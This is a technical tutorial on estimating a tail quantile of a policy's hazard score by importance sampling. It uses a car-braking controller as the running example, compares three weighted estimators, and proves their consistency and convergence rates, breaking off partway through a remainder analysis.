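# Estimating a Tail Quantile of a Policy's Failure Score by Importance Sampling, and Proving the Estimate Consistent

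## The quantity to be estimated and why ordinary testing misses it

A tail quantile of a failure score is the level that the score exceeds in only a small, chosen share of cases, such as one in a thousand or one in a million. Finance calls this quantity value-at-risk, and robotics has borrowed the name. Importance sampling can estimate it when bad cases are rare. The evaluator draws tests from a distribution that makes failures common, then weights each result to correct for the change in distribution. An estimate is consistent if it converges to the true value as the number of tests grows.

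### From one braking test to a tail quantile

The policy is the system under test, which must stay unchanged between tests. It could be a controller that brakes a car when a collision looks likely, a walking robot's controller, a software agent or a language model. In its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), Euro NCAP, the European body that rates new cars for safety, judges many braking controllers of this kind by relative impact speed, the speed at which the car is closing on its target when it hits.

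Each test specifies the gap to the car ahead, both cars' speeds, the road's grip, how hard the leading car brakes, and the sensor noise. We call this list the test parameter θ. A simulator runs the controller at θ and returns a hazard score h(θ), which is higher for worse failures. Here h(θ) is the impact speed in km/h, or zero if the car stops in time. Because θ includes everything random, the same θ always produces the same score.

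The deployment distribution P describes how often each circumstance θ occurs where the controller will be used. Euro NCAP scores cars without such a distribution. It tests a fixed grid of speeds and impact positions and awards each cell points by colour band. This is a sensible way to compare cars, but some cells represent more common situations than others, so a share of cells can't be converted into a share of drives without P.

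With P in hand, the exceedance probability is the chance of a score above a threshold t:

G(t) = P(h(θ) > t).

Fix a tail level u, the share of cases allowed above the line. The tail quantile is then

q = inf{t : G(t) ≤ u},

where "inf", the infimum, here just means the smallest such t.

Suppose the controller fails to stop in 0.8% of cases, and the share of cases with an impact above a given speed halves with every further 10 km/h. Then G(0) = 0.008, G(10) = 0.004, G(20) = 0.002 and G(30) = 0.001. The pattern continues up to 130 km/h, which no impact exceeds. The tail quantile is 30 km/h at u = 0.001 and about 63 km/h at u = 0.0001.

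Papers label the same quantile in different ways, which makes it easy to misread. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, use the share of cases at or below it, 0.999, while Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Robotics*, use the share above it, 0.001.

A safety requirement usually limits how often something may happen, for example that no more than one case in a thousand may exceed 30 km/h. This requirement is G(30) ≤ 0.001, which is equivalent to q ≤ 30 when u = 0.001. In general, q ≤ t exactly when G(t) ≤ u. If G(t) ≤ u, then t belongs to the set whose infimum is q, so q ≤ t. Conversely, suppose q ≤ t. G never increases as the threshold rises, so G(s) ≤ u for every s above q. As s falls towards q, the set of cases scoring above s grows to include every case scoring above q, so G(s) tends to G(q),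 and therefore G(q) ≤ u. This step relies on the strict inequality in the definition of G. Since t ≥ q, G(t) ≤ G(q) ≤ u. Vincent and colleagues use the equivalence at threshold zero to turn a bound on the quantile into a bound on the probability of breaking a constraint. Much of the consistency proof will also rely on the equivalence, because it replaces a question about a quantile with one about a probability.

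### How the quantile differs from its neighbours

The most closely related quantity is the failure probability at a fixed threshold, which is G(t) for one t chosen in advance. If 50 km/h counts as a catastrophe, the hypothetical controller has a failure probability of 0.00025. With a quantile, the evaluator instead fixes the frequency and estimates the severity. A quantile suits cases where nobody can defend a particular threshold but people can agree on what frequency is low enough.

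Neither number depends on how far the worst scores exceed q. If every impact between 30 and 130 km/h were replaced with one at 130, q would stay at 30. The tail mean, or conditional value-at-risk, would change because it averages the score over the worst share u of cases. For the invented controller, it would rise from about 44 km/h to 130.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, describe a policy whose cost is 0 in 90 episodes out of 100 and 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, within their budget of 25, but the mean of its worst tenth is 100. At u = 0.1, the quantile q is 0, because exactly a tenth of the episodes score above zero, which the definition allows. At u = 0.09, q jumps to 100. Anyone who reports a single quantile of a score with jumps like this should also look at the neighbouring levels.

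Their measurements suggest that the gap between average and tail cost can be large in practice. On one simulated navigation task, policies trained with CPO, an algorithm that tries to keep average cost within the budget, had a mean cost of 19 overall and 139 in the worst tenth of cases.

One reason not to always use the tail mean is that data alone cannot bound it from above. Vincent and colleagues point out that an adversary can always assign a tiny probability to an arbitrarily high score. That probability can be too small for the score to appear in the sample, yet the score can be high enough to raise the tail mean above any claimed limit. Any upper bound on the tail mean from finitely many tests therefore requires outside knowledge of how bad a score can be. A bound on the quantile does not, because the quantile doesn't depend on how high the scores beyond it are. For impact speeds, this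 knowledge is easy to obtain because a car's impact speed cannot exceed the speed it was traveling. Other scores may have no natural upper limit.

The quantile has a second defect, which Akella and colleagues describe in the language of risk theory. It is not subadditive, so the risk of a sum can exceed the sum of the risks. Suppose a controller crashes at 50 km/h in eight cases out of 10,000 and otherwise stops. At u = 0.001, the quantile of its impact speed is zero. If two cars use this controller and crash independently, the chance of at least one crash is about 0.0016. This is above the tail level, so the quantile of their summed impact speeds is 50 km/h. Zero quantiles for separate components therefore don't guarantee a zero quantile for the whole system.

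The most extreme summary of the scores is the worst case, the largest score any θ can produce. It is close to useless for braking, because no brakes can prevent a collision with an obstacle that appears a metre from the bumper, so the worst impact speed is 130 km/h for good and bad software alike. The tail quantile q is also a worst case, but one taken after some cases are discarded. If the discarded set has total probability at most u and is chosen to make the largest remaining score as small as possible, that remaining score is q. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) proves this identity for utilities, where higher is better, and the version here reverses the signs.

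Searching for failures is also a different task from estimating q. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation*, distinguish between finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Estimating q belongs with the third task. A search that finds a crash at 120 km/h in an afternoon helps the engineers who must fix it, but it doesn't measure how often such crashes happen.

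### The probability needed from here on

The expectation E[X] of a random quantity X is the average of its values, weighted by their probabilities. The variance is the expected squared distance of X from E[X], and its square root, the standard deviation, measures spread in the units of X. When θ varies continuously, as a gap in metres does, each exact value has probability zero, so we describe P by a density, a function whose integral over a region equals the probability of that region.

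The exceedance probability G(t) is an expectation. Let X equal 1 when h(θ) > t and 0 otherwise. Then E[X] = 1 × G(t) + 0 × (1 − G(t)) = G(t), and the variance of X is G(t)(1 − G(t)). The share of tests that score above t is the average of X over all the tests, so any result about averages applies to it.

Draws are independent when the result of one leaves the probabilities for the others unchanged. By the law of large numbers, if X₁, X₂, … are independent copies of a quantity X with a finite expectation, their running average converges to E[X] with probability one. This means that the infinite sequences of draws whose average does not converge to E[X] together have probability zero. Such sequences do exist, since a coin could in principle land heads forever. For braking tests, the share of the first n scores above t converges to G(t) with probability one as n grows.

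The law of large numbers requires the tests to be independent draws from the distribution of interest. Vincent and colleagues assume this and a simulator that matches reality exactly, but concede that neither assumption will hold exactly in practice. Ordinary testing runs into trouble because, even when both assumptions hold, the law gives no guarantee for any particular number of tests n.

### Sorting the scores, and running out of them

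The ordinary method, plain Monte Carlo, draws θ₁, …, θₙ independently from P, runs the policy on each and sorts the scores. It replaces G(t) with the share of tests that scored above t, and takes the smallest t at which that share is at most u. At most nu scores can then lie above the estimate, so if k is nu rounded down to a whole number, the estimate is the (k+1)th largest score.

With 100,000 tests and u = 0.001, the empirical quantile is the 101st largest score, so 100 results are worse. With 1,000 tests, it is the second largest. (Some conventions take the largest, or interpolate between the two.) The exact values of the other 998 scores don't affect the estimate as long as they are smaller.

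An estimate that depends on one or two scores varies widely between test campaigns and is usually too low, which makes the policy look safer than it is. The second-largest of 1,000 scores exceeds the true quantile only if at least two scores do. Each score does so with probability 0.001, so the chance that none does is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, about 0.37, and the chance that exactly one does is also about 0.37. The evaluator would therefore report a quantile below the true one in nearly three out of four campaigns. For the invented controller, whose true value is 30 km/h, the middle 90% of estimates would range from about 8 to 45 km/h. The relative error grows as the tail gets rarer.

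When u is below 1/n, k is zero and the estimate is the sample maximum, whatever the true quantile is. With 1,000 tests of the invented controller, the estimate is therefore the same for the quantile at one in 10,000 as for the quantile at one in 100,000, although the true values are 63 and 96 km/h. *Probabilistic Model Validation for Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (2014) also warns that, in general, the largest sampled value is not guaranteed to be close to the true worst case.

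The chance that no test at all lands above q is (1 − u)ⁿ, since each of n independent tests must miss a region of probability u. (If scores pile up exactly at q, the region above it can be smaller than u and the chance of missing it larger.)

| Tail level u | 1,000 tests | 10,000 tests | 1,000,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 37% | 0.005% | practically 0 |
| 0.0001 | 90% | 37% | practically 0 |
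| 0.000001 | 99.9% | 99% | 37% |

With n = 1/u tests, the chance of seeing no score beyond the quantile is about 37% for any small u, because (1 − u)^(1/u) is close to 1/e. *Adaptive Importance Sampling for Efficient Stochastic Root Finding and Quantile Estimation* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) gives a rule of thumb based on this arithmetic, that plain sampling needs roughly 1/u draws before it yields meaningful information. That number is a bare minimum, since a 95% chance of seeing at least one score beyond the quantile takes about three times as many tests.

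Trained policies do fail this rarely. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied a simulated humanoid trained to stand upright. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. At that rate, 100,000 random test episodes would have a 40% chance of containing no fall, and 300,000, as many as were used in training, would still have about a 1 in 15 chance. DNV, a Norwegian assurance company, warns in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* that "we did not observe failures" can mislead, because ordinary testing may have missed the places where failures happen.

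Those places can be small and well defined. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, simulated a car braking to avoid hitting the car ahead. They took a set of starting conditions that is safe if the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, then let it brake at only 3. The starting conditions that led to collisions lay in a thin region along the edge of the set. They used 100 million runs of plain sampling to estimate the overall collision probability precisely, at 0.00845. That figure covers collisions of any severity, while a quantile at 0.001 depends on only about the worst eighth of them. Almost all the computation went to runs in which the car stopped in time, but an evaluator with a simulator can choose which starting conditions to run.

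## How weighted tests give a quantile estimate

An evaluator who picks harsh starting conditions sees failures far more often than they would occur in deployment, so the share of failing tests overestimates G(t). Each test therefore needs a correction that depends on how much more often its starting conditions appear in testing than in deployment.

### The weighting identity

Call the distribution that supplies the tests the proposal distribution, Q. Suppose for now that θ has finitely many possible values, with probabilities P(θ) in deployment and Q(θ) in testing. Write 1{h(θ) > t} for the indicator that equals 1 when the score is above t and 0 otherwise. The exceedance probability adds up the deployment probabilities of all the cases that score above t:

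G(t) = Σ P(θ) · 1{h(θ) > t}.

Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(θ) changes nothing:

G(t) = Σ Q(θ) · [P(θ)/Q(θ)] · 1{h(θ) > t}.

The ratio in square brackets is the importance weight w(θ). What remains is an average over draws from Q, so

G(t) = E_Q[w(θ) · 1{h(θ) > t}],

where E_Q is the expectation when θ comes from Q. Dong and Nakayama, in *A Tutorial on Quantile Estimation via Monte Carlo*, derive the same identity for continuous θ, where densities replace the probabilities and an integral replaces the sum. The division only makes sense if Q can produce every θ that occurs in deployment and scores above t. The identity places no other demand on the policy or the simulator, which can both be black boxes.

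The invented braking controller's impact speed exceeds 30 km/h in one drive in a thousand. Suppose that 1% of drives are on ice and that the controller always stops in time on other roads. On ice, it hits something in 80% of drives, and its impact speed exceeds 30 km/h in 10% of all icy drives. The evaluator puts half the tests on ice and changes nothing else. Each icy test then has weight 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each of the others has weight 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. About 5% of all tests score above 30 km/h, all of them on ice, so the weighted estimate is about 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, which matches the deployment rate. In 1,000 tests, the evaluator can expect 50 such impacts, compared with one under plain sampling.

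The weights here are easy to compute because Q differs from P in only one respect. When the components of θ are independent under both distributions, the weight is a product of one ratio per component, and every component whose distribution the evaluator did not change contributes a factor of 1. For example, if the tests differ from deployment only in how often there is ice, the evaluator can compute the weights without knowing the density of the sensor noise.

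### From weights to a quantile

Draw θ₁, …, θₙ independently from Q, and write hᵢ and wᵢ for the score and weight of test i. The identity suggests replacing the expectation with an average:

Ĝ(t) = (1/n) Σ wᵢ · 1{hᵢ > t}.

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its expectation is exactly G(t) for any number of tests. As an average of independent terms, it also obeys the law of large numbers at each fixed t. The quantile estimate applies the definition of q to the estimated curve:

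q̂ = inf{t : Ĝ(t) ≤ u}.

Peter Glynn proposed this estimator in 1996. *Efficient Calculation of Risk Measures by Importance Sampling* (Hult and Svensson, 2009) uses it for extreme financial losses. *Some Asymptotic Regimes for Quantile Estimation* (Nakayama and Tuffin, 2024) restates it for any output computed from random inputs, such as h(θ) here.

Nobody has to search over thresholds to find q̂. Ĝ is a staircase that drops by wᵢ/n at each score hᵢ, so a sort is enough:

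1. Draw n tests from Q, run the policy on each, and record its score and weight.
2. Sort the tests from the worst score down.
3. Add up the weights in that order until the running sum first exceeds nu.
4. Report the score at which this happens.

The reported score s equals q̂ because it is the smallest t for which Ĝ(t) ≤ u. The tests that score strictly above s all come earlier in the order, so their weights add up to at most nu, and Ĝ(s) ≤ u. For any t below s, the sum also includes the test that pushed it past nu, so Ĝ(t) > u. Tests with equal scores can go in any order.

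The index formula for this estimator in Dong and Nakayama's tutorial has its inequality reversed, and would return the largest score whenever that score's weight is at most nu. Implementations based on the tutorial should use its definition of the estimator as an inverse instead.

If Q is the same as P, every weight is 1, so the running sum counts tests and the estimate is the ordinary empirical quantile. With 1,000 tests and u = 0.001, nu is 1, and this sum first exceeds 1 at the second largest score. When half the tests are on ice, the sum needs 51 icy tests at 0.02 each to exceed 1, so the estimate is the 51st largest score. The middle 90% of estimates then run from about 27 to 33 km/h, compared with 8 to 45 km/h for plain sampling with the same number of tests.

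The running sum can cause problems at either end. If the worst test alone has a weight above nu, q̂ is the sample maximum, as in plain testing with too few tests. If all the weights together total no more than nu, every threshold satisfies Ĝ(t) ≤ u, and the data give no finite estimate unless the score has a natural floor such as 0 km/h. This happens when the evaluator has drawn almost only extreme cases.

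### Weighting the cases below the threshold

Glynn gave a second estimator as well. The share of cases scoring at or below t is also an expectation, so the same argument gives an estimate of the distribution function:

F̂(t) = (1/n) Σ wᵢ · 1{hᵢ ≤ t}.

The evaluator then takes the smallest t at which F̂(t) ≥ 1 − u. With exact probabilities, this condition is equivalent to G(t) ≤ u, since G(t) and the distribution function add up to 1. In a sample, however, their estimates add up to the average weight, w̄ = (1/n) Σ wᵢ, because each test counts towards exactly one of them. If Q covers all of P, the expected weight is Σ Q(θ) · P(θ)/Q(θ) = Σ P(θ) = 1, but the average in any one sample can be above or below 1.

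Substituting F̂(t) = w̄ − Ĝ(t) into the condition F̂(t) ≥ 1 − u turns it into

Ĝ(t) ≤ u + (w̄ − 1).

So the distribution-function version is the tail version run at level u + w̄ − 1 instead of u. The difference would hardly matter for a median, but at u = 0.001 an average weight of 1.03 raises the level to 0.031. An average weight of 0.97 makes the level negative, and then no threshold can satisfy the condition. *Quantile estimation with adaptive importance sampling* (2010) states formally that weighted functions of this kind are not genuine distribution functions, because they need not rise to 1.

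In the ice example with 1,000 tests, the average weight has a standard deviation of about 0.03. The distribution-function version gives no estimate in about 49 campaigns out of 100. In another 41 or so, the average weight is so high that it reports 0 km/h, which would mean the car stops in time in at least 999 cases out of 1,000. The tail version uses the same tests and gives an estimate near 30 km/h. The distribution-function version's errors come entirely from the non-icy tests, which each have a weight of 1.98 and no bearing on severe crashes. A few more or fewer of these tests than expected changes F̂ by more than the entire tail probability.

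*Confidence Intervals for Quantiles Using Sectioning When Applying Variance-Reduction Techniques* (Nakayama, 2014) reports Glynn's advice to weight the upper tail for quantiles near the top of the distribution and to use F̂ for quantiles near the bottom. The advice is easy to misapply because the dangerous end of the distribution differs between fields. *Asymptotic representations for importance-sampling estimators of value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk* (Sun and Hong, 2010) uses F̂ throughout, but it studies portfolio values, where the low values are the dangerous ones, and it suggests a change of sign for the right tail. After that change, its estimator adds up the weights of the worst hazard scores and differs from Glynn's tail version only when a running sum equals nu exactly. Applying the formula to hazard scores without changing the sign gives the unstable version.

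### Dividing by the sum of the weights

A third version forces the weights to average 1 by dividing by their sum:

Ĝ_N(t) = Σ wᵢ · 1{hᵢ > t} / Σ wᵢ.

This is called self-normalised importance sampling. *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification* (2026) points out that the normalised estimates of the exceedance probability and the distribution function always sum to 1, so it no longer matters which side of the threshold the evaluator weights. Since Ĝ_N(t) = Ĝ(t)/w̄, the condition Ĝ_N(t) ≤ u is the same as Ĝ(t) ≤ u·w̄. The sorting procedure changes only in that the running sum must exceed u times the total weight instead of n·u.

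An average weight of 1.03 now moves the tail level from 0.001 to 0.00103, whereas the distribution-function version moved it to 0.031. In the ice example, the normalised estimate is usually within three ranks of the 51st largest score.

All three versions can give different estimates with only ten tests. Suppose the four worst scores, on a scale from 0 to 10, are 9.1, 8.4, 7.7 and 7.0, with weights 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05. At u = 0.01, nu = 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. The running sums of the weights are 0.01, 0.03, 0.06 and 0.11. The sum first exceeds 0.1 at the fourth score, so the tail version gives 7.0 without using the other six weights.

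If the ten weights sum to 9.3, F̂ can reach at most 0.93, so it never reaches 0.99 and the distribution-function version gives no estimate. The normalised version needs a running sum above 0.01 × 9.3 = 0.093. The sum again passes this threshold at the fourth score, so the estimate is 7.0.

Now suppose the ten weights sum to 12, and the remaining six tests have scores 5.2, 3.8, 2.5, 1.4, 0.6 and 0, with weights 0.6, 1.2, 2.0, 2.5, 2.7 and 2.89. Counting up from the lowest score, F̂ passes 0.99 at 2.5. But by the tail estimate, about 19% of cases score higher than 2.5, so it is a poor estimate of the score that only 1% exceed. The normalised version requires a running sum above 0.12. The weights of the four worst tests sum to only 0.11, so the estimate drops to the next score, 5.2.

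| Version | Tail level in effect | Weights sum to 9.3 | Weights sum to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail | u | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Distribution function | u + w̄ − 1 | no answer | 2.5 |
| Normalised | u·w̄ | 7.0 | 5.2 |

With ten tests, all of these estimates are coarse. The effective level moved only from 0.01 to 0.012, but the estimate fell from 7.0 to 5.2 because no test scored between those values.

### When only the normalised version will do

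Sometimes the evaluator knows a density only up to a constant. Suppose P starts as a fitted model of gaps, speeds and road grip, and the evaluator then removes the combinations that are physically impossible or in which the cars have already collided. The density over the remaining region is the original density divided by the probability of that region, which may have no formula. Without it, the evaluator can say that one scenario is three times as likely as another, but can't compute the density of either.

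Every weight is then off by the same unknown factor c. *The Wasserstein cost of Importance Sampling* (2026) describes this as the usual situation with unnormalised densities. Taking a ratio fixes it, because c multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of Ĝ_N and cancels. *On importance sampling and independent Metropolis-Hastings with an unbounded weight function* (2024) treats the normalised version as the standard form of importance sampling for this reason. In the tail version, c does not cancel. If the evaluator's weights are all twice what they should be, the running sum exceeds nu too early and the result estimates the quantile at u/2. But the ratio also requires the sum of the weights to be right, so Q must cover the ordinary cases of P as well as the failures.

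The normalised estimate is also biased at any finite number of tests. With a single test, the weight cancels against itself, and Ĝ_N(t) is 1 if that test scores above t and 0 if it doesn't. Its expectation is the failure rate under Q, which in the ice example is 5% at 30 km/h where the deployment rate is 0.1%. The bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n:

E[Ĝ_N(t)] − G(t) ≈ (G(t) · E_Q[w²] − E_Q[w² · 1{h > t}]) / n.

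For 1,000 tests in the ice example this comes to about 0.2% of the true probability, far less than the random error.

Unbiasedness is a limited argument for the tail version, because it applies to the probability estimate and doesn't carry over to the quantile estimate. The invented controller's exceedance probability halves with every 10 km/h. If Ĝ is 50% too high near the quantile, q̂ is about 6 km/h too high, but if Ĝ is 50% too low, q̂ is 10 km/h too low. Errors that average to zero in the probability therefore make the quantile estimate too low on average. The effect can be small in practice. Nakayama simulated the completion time of a project with 15 tasks of random length, repeating each experiment 10,000 times. With 100 runs per experiment, the plain sampling estimate of the time exceeded in 1% of cases was about 5% too low on average. The tail version, using a proposal that lengthened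 the tasks, gave an estimate 0.3% too low on average.

When both densities are fully known, normalising can make the estimate noisier. *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification* gives an example with two cases, one that always fails and one that never does. The failing case has a small probability ε in deployment, and testing draws each case half the time, so failing tests have weight 2ε and the rest have weight 2(1 − ε). If 55 of 100 tests happen to be failures, the tail version overestimates ε by 10%. The normalised version overestimates it by about 22%, because the extra failures have small weights, so they raise the numerator and also lower the sum of the weights. For small ε and many tests, the normalised estimate has about four times the variance of the tail version, or twice the standard error.

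Normalising does better on some other problems, but a proposal built to find failures tends to produce this pattern, with small weights on the failures and large ones on everything else. The tail version is therefore the better starting point for an evaluator who can compute the exact weights. The average weight is still a useful check. If it is many standard errors from 1, one of the densities may be wrong, or Q may be missing part of P.

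## Proof that the estimate converges

The proof assumes that the tests are independent draws from one fixed proposal Q, and that the tail level u stays the same as the number of tests n grows. (A proposal that adapts to earlier results makes the draws dependent, and they then need a different law of large numbers.)

### Two thresholds are enough

At any fixed threshold t, Ĝ(t) is an average of independent terms w·1{h > t}, so it converges to G(t) with probability one. This result doesn't apply directly at q̂, because q̂ varies from sample to sample.

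We can get around this by using the equivalence between quantiles and probabilities: q ≤ t exactly when G(t) ≤ u. Its proof used only the facts that G never rises and that its value at any point is the limit of its values just to the right. The staircase Ĝ has both properties, so q̂ ≤ t exactly when Ĝ(t) ≤ u.

Now choose a tolerance γ > 0. The equivalence gives

q̂ > q + γ exactly when Ĝ(q + γ) > u,

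q̂ ≤ q − γ exactly when Ĝ(q − γ) ≤ u.

If the quantile estimate is off by more than γ, the estimated tail probability must therefore be wrong at q + γ or q − γ. Neither threshold depends on the sample, so the law of large numbers applies at both.

What remains is to compare the true curve with u at these thresholds. Below the quantile, G(q − γ) > u, because q is the infimum of the thresholds where G is at most u. Above it, the definition gives only G(q + γ) ≤ u, and the proof needs the strict inequality G(q + γ) < u for every γ > 0. In other words, G must not stay level at exactly u to the right of q. With this condition, the proof takes three steps:

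1. Ĝ(q − γ) converges to G(q − γ), which is above u. From some n onwards Ĝ(q − γ) is itself above u, so q̂ > q − γ.
2. Ĝ(q + γ) converges to G(q + γ), which is below u. From some n onwards Ĝ(q + γ) is below u, so q̂ ≤ q + γ.
3. Repeat this for γ = 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Each γ has a set of exceptional sequences with probability zero, and countably many such sets still have probability zero together. For every other sequence, q̂ ends up within every tolerance of q and stays there.

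So q̂ → q with probability one. For the invented braking controller, with q = 30 km/h and γ = 5, G(25) ≈ 0.0014 is above u = 0.001 and G(35) ≈ 0.0007 is below it. Once Ĝ is close enough to G that Ĝ(25) > u > Ĝ(35), q̂ must lie between 25 and 35 km/h.

The proof doesn't assume finite variance or that the score has a density. The law of large numbers requires only a finite expectation, and here the expectation is G(t), which is at most 1. Q has to cover only the cases that score above q − γ for some small γ, because an error larger than a big tolerance is also larger than a small one, so it is enough to prove convergence for small tolerances.

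The condition on the upper side excludes some cases. Tetteh and Fleming's policy, whose cost is either 0 or 100, violates it at u = 0.1 because G equals 0.1 from 0 to 100. The University of Washington's *Empirical Process Proof of the Asymptotic Distribution of Sample Quantiles* takes the left end of such a flat stretch as the quantile, as the definition of q does here, but the estimate need not converge to that end.

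The same three steps prove convergence for the normalised version, whose curve Ĝ_N also never rises, and for the distribution-function version, with its own curve in place of Ĝ. Both versions require Q to cover all of P.

### How quickly large errors become rare

The law of large numbers gives no rate of convergence, so an evaluator cannot tell from the proof so far whether a thousand tests are enough. Proving a rate requires some control over the size of the weights.

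Suppose that every test scoring above q − γ has weight at most C. Each term w·1{h > t} then lies between 0 and C at both thresholds. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of such terms can stray from its expectation:

P(average exceeds its expectation by d or more) ≤ exp(−2nd²/C²),

and the same limit holds for falling short by d.

The inequality follows from Markov's inequality, which states that P(Y ≥ a) ≤ E[Y]/a for any non-negative quantity Y and any a > 0. We apply this to Y = exp(λS), where S is the sum of the n terms minus its expectation and λ is any positive number. Because the terms are independent, E[Y] is a product of n factors, one per term. Each factor is at most exp(λ²C²/8) because each term lies in an interval of length C. The probability that S is at least nd is therefore at most exp(−λnd + nλ²C²/8), which is smallest when λ = 4d/C².

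For the quantile, let d be the smaller of the two gaps G(q − γ) − u and u − G(q + γ). Adding the chances of failure at the two thresholds gives

P(|q̂ − q| > γ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nd²/C²).

In the ice example, only icy tests produce impacts, so C = 0.02. With γ = 5 km/h, the smaller gap is d ≈ 0.00029, and the bound falls to 5% at about 8,600 tests and to about 0.1% at twice that number. Plain sampling has C = 1 and would need 2,500 times as many tests, about 21.5 million, to reach the 5% bound.

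These figures are pessimistic because Hoeffding's inequality uses the largest possible size of each term and does not account for most terms being zero. With 1,000 tests, the bound is above 1 and therefore uninformative, while the actual chance of an error above 5 km/h is only about 1%.

Sun and Hong prove a bound of this form with (C + 1)² in place of C². Their bound is valid but looser than necessary, because subtracting a constant from a term doesn't widen its range. The difference hardly matters when C is large, but in the ice example (C + 1)² is about 2,600 times C², so their bound would require over 22 million tests, slightly more than plain sampling. C² is therefore the better choice for planning a test campaign.

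Weights with no upper limit need another argument. Suppose instead that the weights of the tail cases have a finite moment of some order p above 2, meaning that E_Q[w^p · 1{h > q − γ}] is finite. Sun and Hong apply Markov's inequality to |S|^p:

P(|S| ≥ nd) ≤ E[|S|^p] / (nd)^p.

Rosenthal's inequality limits the numerator. Write Y for one term minus its expectation. Then E[|S|^p] is at most a constant, depending only on p, times the larger of n·E[|Y|^p] and (n·E[Y²])^(p/2). With p above 2, n^(p/2) eventually outgrows n, so the numerator grows no faster than n^(p/2). Dividing by (nd)^p leaves

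P(|q̂ − q| > γ) ≤ K / (n^(p/2) · d^p)

for large n, where K depends on p and on the variance of the terms. If p = 4, doubling the number of tests divides this bound by 4. The corresponding step for bounded weights squares the exponential factor.

The slower rate is at least partly a property of the estimate itself. If a single test scores above q + γ with a weight above nu, that test alone raises Ĝ(q + γ) above u, and so q̂ is above q + γ. If the probability of a weight above x falls only like a power of x, the probability of getting such a test among n tests also falls only like a power of n.

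The main theorem in *Large Deviations for Weighted Empirical Measures Arising in Importance Sampling* (Hult and Nyquist, 2012) gives exponential rates for weighted samples under the stronger assumption that E_Q[exp(αw)], taken over the important region, is finite for every α > 0. Bounded weights always satisfy this assumption. The theory gives the exponential rate I itself rather than only a bound on it, and an evaluator who accepts an error probability of δ needs roughly log(1/δ)/I tests. *Moderate Deviations for Importance Sampling Estimators of Risk Measures* (Nyquist, 2013) assumes the same exponential moments are finite to study errors that shrink with n, but more slowly than 1/√n.

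An estimate that is too low, the more dangerous error, is easier to control than one that is too high. The terms are never negative, so their average can't fall far below its expectation because of one freak value. For x ≥ 0, e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2. Putting this into the argument for Hoeffding's inequality gives

The probability that the estimate q̂ falls below the true quantile q by at least γ satisfies P(q̂ ≤ q − γ) ≤ exp(−n · (G(q − γ) − u)² / (2s)), where s = E_Q[w² · 1{h > q − γ}].

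A finite second moment is enough here, although a large s makes the bound weak. In the ice example with 1,000 tests, the bound gives at most a 5% chance that the estimate is 25 km/h or less.

### From rare errors to no more errors

Convergence with probability one means that an evaluator who keeps adding tests and recomputes q̂ after each one will, with probability one, eventually stop seeing errors above any fixed size. A small probability of such an error at each n doesn't guarantee this. If the probability at n were 1/n, for instance, the expected number of such errors would be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite.

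If the probabilities that |q̂ − q| > γ have a finite sum over all sample sizes n, then by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, with probability one, the error stays at or below γ from some sample size on. To see why, let N be the number of sample sizes at which the error exceeds γ. The expectation of N is the sum of these probabilities. If it is finite, N is finite with probability one, because a count that is infinite with positive probability has an infinite expectation. Estimates at successive sample sizes are strongly dependent because they share nearly all their tests, but the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations even for dependent variables.

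The exponential bound has a finite sum, and so does the bound proportional to n^(−p/2) when p is above 2. At p = 2 the latter is proportional to 1/n and its sum diverges, so Sun and Hong's argument needs a moment of order strictly above 2. In the ice example, Hoeffding's bound limits the expected number of sample sizes with an error above 5 km/h to about 4,000, and the true number is much smaller. The evaluator can't determine from the lemma when the last such error has passed.

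For a fixed tolerance, this only proves again what the law of large numbers already gave. Its real use is that γ can now shrink as n grows. Suppose the score has a positive density f(q) at the quantile under P, so that G falls by about f(q)·γ over a short distance γ. Take

γₙ = (2C / f(q)) · √(log n / n).

For large n, both gaps are at least f(q)·γₙ/2 = C·√(log n / n), so Hoeffding's bound is at most 2·exp(−2 log n) = 2/n². The sum of 2/n² over n is finite, so with probability one the error is below γₙ for all sufficiently large n. If we assume only a finite moment of order p, the same argument works for tolerances of order n^(−1/2 + 1/p + δ), for any δ > 0.

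### The estimate written as an average

A quantile estimate is one score picked from a sorted list, which makes it awkward to analyse. But it is almost an average. R. R. Bahadur proved this for plain sampling in 1966, and Sun and Hong extended his result to weighted samples. Changed from their lower tail to the upper one, the formula is

q̂ = q + (Ĝ(q) − u) / f(q) + Rₙ.

Since Ĝ(q) is an average of independent terms, the right-hand side is the sum of the true quantile, an average with mean zero, and a remainder Rₙ. Ghosh (1971), in *A New Proof of the Bahadur Representation of Quantiles and an Application*, also writes Bahadur's formula in terms of the share of scores above the quantile, and traces the formula's informal use to Karl Pearson.

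Suppose that 55 of 1,000 tests in the ice example score above 30 km/h, instead of the expected 50. Then Ĝ(30) = 55 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.0011. The estimate is the 51st largest score, so counting down from the top stops five scores before it reaches 30 km/h. Near 30 km/h the tests produce about 3.5 scores per km/h, so five scores span about 1.4 km/h. The formula gives the same answer, since f(30) is about 0.000069 per km/h and 0.0001/0.000069 ≈ 1.4. The estimate should therefore be close to 31.4 km/h.

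It won't be exactly that, for reasons that correspond to the three parts of the remainder. Write

f(q)·(q̂ − q) = Ĝ(q) − u + r₁ + r₂ + r₃,

with

- r₁ = f(q)·(q̂ − q) − [G(q) − G(q̂)], the error from treating G as a straight line between q and q̂;
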